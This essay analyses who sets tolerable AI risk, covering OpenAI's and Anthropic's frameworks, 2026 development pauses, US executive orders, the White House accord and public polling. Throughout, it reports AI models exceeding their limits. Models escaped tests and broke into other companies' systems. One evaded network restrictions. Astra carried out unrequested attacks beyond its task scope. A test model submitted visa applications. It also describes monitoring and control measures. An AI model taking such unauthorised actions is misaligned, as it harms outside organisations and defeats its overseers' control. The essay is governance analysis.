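No one in this sequence compares a probability of harm with a limit. The thresholds describe in some detail what a model can do, but "sufficiently minimize" could mean almost any level of risk. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the trick requests. Other safeguards back up those refusals, but the framework sets no numerical limit on how many attempts may get past all of them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this complaint in 2025, calling it "very unclear what level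 of assurance would suffice". The American space launch rules, by contrast, have numerical triggers.

A perfect test score doesn't supply the missing probability either. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1 per cent, and it may behave differently in other kinds of test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. OpenAI had described Astra as its best model at staying within its authorised scope. The tests differed, so both results may be accurate, but a decision-maker who saw only OpenAI's results would have a very different view of the risk from one who saw only the institute's.

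### How Anthropic draws its lines

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could substitute for the few experts able to design new ones. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage. The last covers AI that automates research, especially research on AI.

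Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In its example of doubling, developers start from a pace at which they triple their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

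Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February 2026. In the July version, it settled a case that readers had raised, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. Because Anthropic writes the definition, it decides this question. Its choice is defensible, though a critic could reply that a company so dependent on AI to do its research already needs the stronger safeguards.

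Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release should continue. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

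The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. In a politicised process, voters or their representatives would make that trade-off. At Anthropic, two executives make it, under a policy the board can change after consulting the trust.

### The promise to pause

In the original version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it reached a new level of capability without adequate protections. In the May 2025 version, it still committed to reducing risk to "acceptable levels" whenever it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place.

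On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a conditional promise. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped, Anthropic said, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

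| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model over the research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
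| A close competitor has such a model and weak safety measures | Nothing about delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause |

The last row describes the race that worries people most, and in that case Anthropic keeps complete discretion. An April revision clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. The promises in the first two rows also apply only to models over the research threshold, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger them.

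The argument for the change holds only if a pause by one developer makes the others more dangerous. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9 per cent. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 3.9 per cent. The others might become more dangerous, for instance because they hurry to take the absent company's customers or lose the benefit of its research, but anyone making the argument would have to show this in the particular case.

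With the same numbers, an industry can justify a risk that none of its members would accept alone, because each of the five can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the other four. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring both its board and the trust to approve the Risk Report when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

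Some people had understood the old promise as firm. A commenter in the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had nearly always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Others disputed that reading. Under either reading, nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

OpenAI had loosened its rules earlier. Under the original limits, quoted in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or below. In April 2025, the company said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The old limits might not have stopped Astra, since they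 applied to the risk left after safeguards, which OpenAI would also have judged itself.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some frontier training, announced 18 August | OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems | OpenAI | None required |
| Pause in Astra work that fell short of new security rules, 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | OpenAI | OpenAI planned to invite government and independent testers |
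| Halt to some cyber tests and riskier training for several weeks, described 31 August | Followed the discovery that Anthropic models had broken into real systems during tests | Anthropic | None required |
| Designation of Astra as Critical, 1 September, and release, 3 September | Further tests of the model and its safeguards | OpenAI | UK institute tested a pre-release version but could not block it |
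| Eleven-day halt to work on the most capable models, from September | A model in training got past its network restrictions | OpenAI | None required |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, reported 28 September | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI | None required |

The first break-in, in July, affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did not involve Astra. In early August, OpenAI separately began to suspect that Astra was unusually dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, and told the public the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the new requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on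 network access and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

OpenAI held back some larger training runs for more than two weeks. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay paused until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there". The company restarted its large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

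Four days after that restart, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on release day. Astra, the company's first Critical model, was released four weeks after the first warning. Meanwhile, OpenAI had decided to rewrite its rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

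The September halt followed a smaller escape, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says the halt lasted 11 days and describes a new "control room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also says that a model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

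These pauses are evidence that safety frameworks are not only for show. OpenAI delayed valuable products, and in August it acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But it is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused. A company whose software has broken into another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its policy. The July break-in also happened while the framework was in force.

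It is also unclear who inside OpenAI made the decisions. In *Path to Astra* the company writes "we" throughout and does not name who judged the safeguards sufficient. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, believes that the Foundation's safety committee is supposed to have an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The group called the Hugging Face break-in the most significant test yet of that arrangement. In its November post OpenAI described a weaker routine, in which the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and the committee oversees them. The power to halt a release could influence decisions without being used, if executives expected the committee to object, but outsiders cannot see whether they did.

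### What outsiders may see and stop

Government institutes can test models before release because the companies let them. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), which reproduces a statement by OpenAI, describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute as voluntary. The US centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and combined them in an attack that worked about half the time. The centre helped estimate the risk, but OpenAI decided what to do about it and fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

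OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company "may" seek outside opinions. Anthropic has more definite rules. It must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewer.

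Anthropic's reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Together they see the whole report, except for anything the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They comment publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

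None of these reviewers can block a decision. They usually receive a report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic would like them to finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and says it may require that later. A damning public review could still embarrass the company into changing course. Campaigners and newspapers can apply the same kind of pressure, but the reviewers would be much better informed.

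In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, where the July and September escapes began, instead of reading about it in a finished report. But this access does not include a veto. Both companies' published frameworks predate the promise, and neither lets an outsider halt a training run or a release. Later that month, six large technology companies accepted the idea of outside auditors in a White House accord, which was also voluntary.

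Safety frameworks also leave a gap between companies. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they are good at controlling decisions inside one organisation but poor at preparing anyone else to respond. Outsiders can learn from a framework what will trigger a review, but little about how the company will reason once the review has been triggered. Mengesha thinks companies resist firmer rules partly because vagueness gives them flexibility with regulators and competitors. In July, the first victim of a failure at OpenAI was another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

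### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model before releasing it.

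The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. This is much less harm than this report means by a catastrophe. The law also sets no threshold for probability. A company has to consider an event that would kill 60 people whether its chance is one in ten or one in ten million, and the company decides which chance is too high. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so the framework is binding, but the developer chooses what to commit to in it.

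Developers can limit what falls under that duty by keeping two sets of documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California and the European Union, and uses its Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two overlap, and the top cyber tier in the first has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold in the second. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in one document and puts its conditional promises to delay in another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary.

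New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It sets no numerical limit on risk either.

Illinois requires an audit by someone outside the company but does not set a tolerable level of risk. How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor must check. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework can find a skipped test or a missing signature, but has no basis for objecting that the framework tolerates too much risk. Anthropic already commissions a review of this kind roughly once a year, and says the review will cover procedure, not outcomes.

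The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require measures to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

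Even so, the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, each developer sets its own criteria for accepting risk and has to justify them. Under OpenAI's framework, the company estimates the risk left after safeguards, allows a margin for error, and records why it considers the result acceptable. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the process for EU purposes. The Commission can disagree afterwards, and its objections might add up to a public standard over time, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. Removing a model from the European market would also do nothing about an accident in a Californian laboratory during the model's training.

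### The judgement that developers have taken over

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that it was never AI developers' job to set the tolerable level of risk. No legislature or international body has agreed on how much risk from AI people should bear. Companies and AI safety organisations have set the level instead, and they have an interest in where it is set. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that developers use the race with China and speculation about extinction to justify weaker limits than those on other dangerous technologies.

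Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the industry of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the terms of safety engineering without their original meaning. A "safety case" is traditionally a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. OpenAI now says that it prepares safety cases for its models. But a general-purpose model has no particular use, and if nobody outside the company has defined "acceptably safe", the company has to set that standard as well as argue that its model meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that a system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways.

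Their paper is mainly about military uses, and parts of it are out of date. Writing in 2025, they stressed how badly AI systems perform and described AI as a decision aid, not a weapon. Both claims are harder to defend for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them on its own. Their main argument still holds. If the abilities are real, more people are exposed to the consequences of a company's judgement, so the case for a public limit is stronger than when they wrote.

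Developers can reply that only they have the knowledge and access to act in time. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra overnight and by the next day had suspended work that did not meet its new rules, much faster than the Cambridge council acted on genetic research. No parliament could shut down a misbehaving model in 35 seconds. Anthropic adds that AI is changing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will be enough.

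Developers' ability to shut down their own systems quickly is a good reason to let them do so and to let them estimate the risks, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. The operators of a nuclear plant can also shut down a reactor in seconds, and they know the reactor better than any official does, but in the United States a public commission decided how much risk people living nearby should bear. Anthropic largely concedes this, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

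The developers' point about pace is harder to answer. OpenAI wrote much of its framework in 2023 and found by August 2026 that it needed rewriting. A limit set by a legislature in 2023 would probably have aged at least as badly. To keep its limits current, a public body would need staff who understood the tests and could examine the models directly. The European Commission now has the legal power to demand access to models, but it still depends on developers to tell it what they are training.

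## Who decides on AI risk through security policy and open politics

The European Commission can order a dangerous AI model off the European market. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, federal officials have mostly had to ask companies to cooperate. In 2026 the president and a task force under his intelligence chief made these requests, which raises the question of whether AI has become a security matter as nuclear weapons did.

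### How American institutions describe the danger

American officials were describing AI as a security problem well before 2026, though they disagreed about what kind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 texts from the debate by government bodies, scientists and think tanks, and news organisations (CNN and the New York Times). They labelled passages using 30 terms, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", taking the first from securitisation theory and adding others after reading the texts. Then they counted how often each label occurred and which labels appeared together in the same passages.

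Some government texts were threat-based, naming an opponent and calling for urgent action, often by the military. Others were risk-based, proposing regulation and monitoring. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly risk-based, with "regulation" making up about 20 per cent of its labels and "militarization" less than 2 per cent. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, was more threat-based. "Regulation" made up about 3 per cent of its labels and "militarization" about 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

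Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the difference mainly by each institution's purpose, since a body that advises on national security looks for enemies and a department that writes rules looks for things to regulate. They also noticed that threat-based documents came mostly from Trump's first term and risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this pattern inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI does not fit it.

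Most of the scientists' texts described AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, but they recommended different responses. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the study classes it as threat-based. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, used equally grave language but recommended research and international governance, so the study classes them as risk-based. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue, with no enemy and no danger to anyone's survival.

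In these texts, at least, calls for a military response went with naming an enemy rather than with talk of catastrophe, which some fear leads to militarisation. The label "catastrophic" appeared on the same passage as "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

The study is too small to support much more than that. The researchers chose the texts, so the counts cannot show how common each pattern was in the wider debate, and a long report receives far more labels than a one-sentence statement. The researchers do not report checking whether a second person would label the texts the same way. The labels also partly measure a text's subject. The highest share for "militarization", 43.7 per cent, is in a Congressional Research Service briefing on AI and national security, and a neutral description of military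 AI would score high on that label even if it recommended nothing. The texts predate Trump's second term, when the White House's approach changed again.

### What the White House asked of companies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in response to fears that new models would make cyberattacks easier. The order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). It does not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a passage quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. So the government could examine a model early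 if the company agreed, but could not stop its release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after several AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

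The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord does not specify a common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set standards themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

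Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) that day, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one does in federal law, including simple ones such as spam filters. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition. Until there is one, the term's use in American documents does not indicate whether a system is more capable than people.

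On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former White House AI adviser David Sacks as participants from outside government. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

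Its powers are harder to establish because the White House had not published them as of early October, as UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* notes. Most of what outsiders knew came from a copy of the charter obtained by the Wall Street Journal and Politico. Under that charter, the Force studies dangers to services such as water, energy and finance, and recommends changes in the law. One change it may examine is requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the body has no statutory authority.

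Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted the charter. Its report is due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027, and must cover civil liberties and the consequences of regulating too much, as well as AI's dangers. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael would build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about hacks and similar failures, while Clayton and the national cyber director would oversee the accord. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

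That week the Force's leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but the leaders had no penalty of their own to impose. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would put controls in place. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

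| Measure in 2026 | What it asks of developers | Whether officials can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | About a month's access to advanced models before release | No |
| September accord | Monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Prompt reports of break-ins and other failures | No, unless Congress acts or another agency uses its own powers |
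| December timetable | The accord's controls by set dates | No |

The timetable still improves on the accord, which set no deadline for companies. From January, journalists and legislators can ask each of the six whether it has an auditor and, if so, who it is.

### Is this securitisation?

Most of these measures are not securitization in the Copenhagen School's strict sense, because Trump did not justify them by a threat to anyone's survival. iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, reports that he does not share the fears of AI executives and experts who warn that the technology could escape control and destroy humanity, and that he says nobody can put the brakes on its development. He gave the Force the task of making sure that the United States "continues to lead the World", but a country can lose its lead in a technology without its survival being in doubt.

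The measures were not exceptional either. Governments have often asked an industry to police itself, and Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023. Officials even used the December meeting to calm people, repeating the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the codes that protect data, did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

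The Paris School would look at the membership list rather than the speeches. An intelligence chief now chairs the main federal body on AI, the defense secretary sits on it, and a Pentagon official is building the channel through which companies will report their failures. No one had to declare an emergency to make these arrangements, but they determine which officials hear about an incident first and give those officials contacts and information that other departments will lack. If a president later declared an emergency over AI, the officials and the channel would already be in place. That is a reason to watch how the Force develops, but it is far from showing that the president has claimed emergency authority.

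The Force is also a test of the explanation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour, that an institution's purpose shapes how it talks. If they are right, a body chaired by an intelligence director should talk about enemies. Clayton's early remarks suggest otherwise. He expects rules for AI to emerge through dialogue and has cited the risk management of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator he once chaired. The person may matter as much as the office, but it is too early to say because the Force has yet to deliver its main report.

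Officials used security powers more forcefully against one company, in a dispute that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic supplied models to the military under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the company could not in good conscience agree. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to an enemy. Anthropic then went to court.

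This is much closer to a securitised process. Officials claimed that national security required a drastic step against a domestic company, and they took it without a vote or a hearing. The dispute was over who decides how much risk is tolerable when the armed forces use AI. Both sides have a respectable argument. A private company has no mandate to decide how a democracy defends itself, and it is awkward for an army to depend on a supplier that can withdraw its product over a policy disagreement. But the department could have bought from another company, and applying a label designed for hostile suppliers punishes a company for its terms of sale. Other developers will have noticed that punishment. Seven months later Anthropic signed the accord alongside its competitors.

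Security measures can also protect people outside the country that adopts them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an American rule requiring companies to guard their models' weights. Officials might adopt it to keep the weights from China, but it would also keep them from criminals and terrorists, to everyone's benefit. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think that many useful rules need no securitisation. Drug makers and airlines must report failures to the government, and nobody regards that as emergency rule. Requiring AI laboratories to report break-ins would be similar. Having the government register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability would be a much larger step, and they expect that it would need a successful security claim first.

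### Congress, the regulators and the courts

The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its promises into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late October, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress that would do so sooner. The bill shares many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. The main difference would be that somebody could take a company to court for violating the statute, whereas a company that breaks its promises under the accord faces embarrassment. A later administration also could not drop a statutory scheme without going back to Congress.

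Some legislators resented being bypassed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plan before Trump announced it. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had said the administration had belatedly found that it needed to redo something it had hastily dismantled in its first year. He called parts of the June order a rehash of proposals in Biden's order. Warner's point illustrates a weakness of governing by executive order, which is that the next president can revoke it. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, and Trump revoked it on his first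 day back in office.

The administration has been more willing to use legal force against the states, several of which have passed their own AI safety laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The politicised process had gone furthest in state legislatures, so if the task force won a series of cases, authority would move away from elected lawmakers. Without a federal statute, it would return to the developers, because a court that strikes down a state law cannot write a national one to replace it.

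In September 2026, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Trump continued to insist that the United States would not slow down.

The second of Amodei's proposals faces an obstacle in competition law. When rivals agree to hold back a product, customers may pay more and wait longer, and such agreements are highly suspect under American antitrust law whatever the motive. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and warn that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise the same concern. A developer that believes a race is dangerous may slow down alone, which might only let a less careful rival take the lead, or slow down together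 with its rivals and risk a lawsuit. Congress could remove this difficulty by exempting agreements on safety, or by imposing the limit itself. Under a private agreement, the companies would also choose the terms, and the public would have no way to know whether they were pausing for safety or acting as a cartel.

Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Unlike the Force, the commission has authority from Congress to demand documents and act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not have would be an obvious target. But the law was not written to address catastrophic risk, and a company that openly disclosed that it was taking such a risk might not have deceived anyone.

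Ferguson chairs the commission and is a vice chair of the Force, which wants companies to report their failures promptly. A company might hesitate to send the Force a frank account of a break-in if Ferguson could use it in an investigation. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by promising not to punish pilots for many of the mistakes they report. There is no similar promise in the published accounts of the Force.

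### What Americans say they want

Polls give a fairly clear answer on whether Americans want AI regulated and a much less clear one on who should do it.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that it would not go far enough. But 62 per cent of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

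When Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine per cent preferred developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. This is better evidence than a question about safety alone would provide, because respondents had to weigh the rules against slower development. But the question combined catastrophic risk with data security, so people who care only about data security would have given the same answer.

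The 2026 figures support the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, relaying a Bloomberg report, cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The article links the public backlash to electricity prices and lost jobs, so the 71 per cent cannot all have been thinking about disasters. The order renaming AI was an attempt to change the public mood, but it does not seem to have had a good start. In another poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 per cent preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

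None of these questions distinguishes between the six powers over a risk. Someone who wants "stricter guardrails" might want Congress to set a limit, an agency to test models, or an outside auditor to check the companies' work. The accord provides only the outside auditor, so its supporters and critics can both claim public support. A more informative poll would describe a specific decision, such as whether to release a model that can break into well-defended computers, and ask who should have the final say. The answers would be less stable, because few people have thought about it, but they would be relevant to the question governments have to settle.

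### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics reasonably suspect that AI companies benefit from warnings about human extinction. A company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning draws lawmakers' attention to future systems and away from what present ones do to workers, people under surveillance and loan applicants whom an algorithm wrongly rejects. It also makes the companies' own staff seem indispensable, because only they can examine the systems. The usual remedies favour the companies already in the lead, since a large developer can pay for auditors and safety teams more easily than a new one, and an agreement to slow down would preserve the current ranking.

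This criticism could hold even if nobody is lying. Companies may hire and promote people who sincerely fear extinction, and give money and attention to outsiders who share that fear, because their views suit the business. Khlaaf and Myers West make a closely related complaint, that such talk excuses weak safety limits. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one of the texts in the discourse study, urged policymakers to address the real risks of AI applications and "not fictional ones".

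A company's motive for warning about AI risk does not make the warning false. Tobacco companies had a strong motive to deny that smoking caused cancer, but medical evidence refuted them, not their motive. Warnings about AI may attract investors, but they also attract regulators, plaintiffs and protesters, and a company that expected strict licensing would have good reason to play the danger down. Many of those who give the warning also have nothing to sell. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for instance, brought together scientists from several countries, including China.

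Events in 2026 count against the version of this criticism that says developers needed the fear of extinction to win gentle treatment. Trump dismissed that fear and still let them police themselves. Enthusiasm served the industry at least as well as fear, and the government's new name for AI exaggerates the technology's power without mentioning any danger. The break-ins that summer also showed that AI systems can do serious things nobody told them to do. They fell far short of extinction, and a sceptic can fairly say that such incidents do not lead to it, but they make it harder to call loss of control a fiction.

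The critics have a stronger case about attention and remedies. A legislature has limited time, and hearings on extinction can crowd out hearings on wrongful arrests. Some remedies address both kinds of harm better than others. A duty to report incidents would cover a model that leaks medical records as well as one that attacks a power grid, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would do nothing to prevent the leak.

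A useful test of a company that warns of catastrophe is whether the remedies it accepts include a rule that somebody else can enforce against it. Signing a voluntary accord does not pass, since a cynical company and a frightened one would both sign. Supporting a law that let a public body block the company's own next model would come much closer. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and Anthropic has written that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments. Both statements go some way towards accepting outside enforcement, but neither company has yet given an outsider the power to stop a release.

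## Arguments for giving the decision to experts, leaders, developers or the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the final decision on releasing their own models, and they can give reasons for doing so, as can the regulators, presidents and voters who claim authority over a dangerous technology. People often start with a good argument for one power over a risk, such as estimating it, and end up claiming another, such as approving it. Setting the arguments out in steps makes this shift easier to notice.

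### The case for experts

1. Decisions about catastrophic technologies require competence, because a mistake could kill very many people.
2. The public lacks that competence.
3. Experts have it.
4. Therefore experts should decide.

Almost everyone accepts that the stakes require competence. The claim that experts have this competence often goes unstated. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) argued that this claim is false.

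Dahl examined "guardianship", an idea going back to Plato that a small elite with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. He tested it on nuclear weapons because they seemed to offer the best case for it. Few subjects are as complicated, and none could affect so many people. To deserve their power, guardians would need to understand what is morally right, know how the world works, and put the public good before their own.

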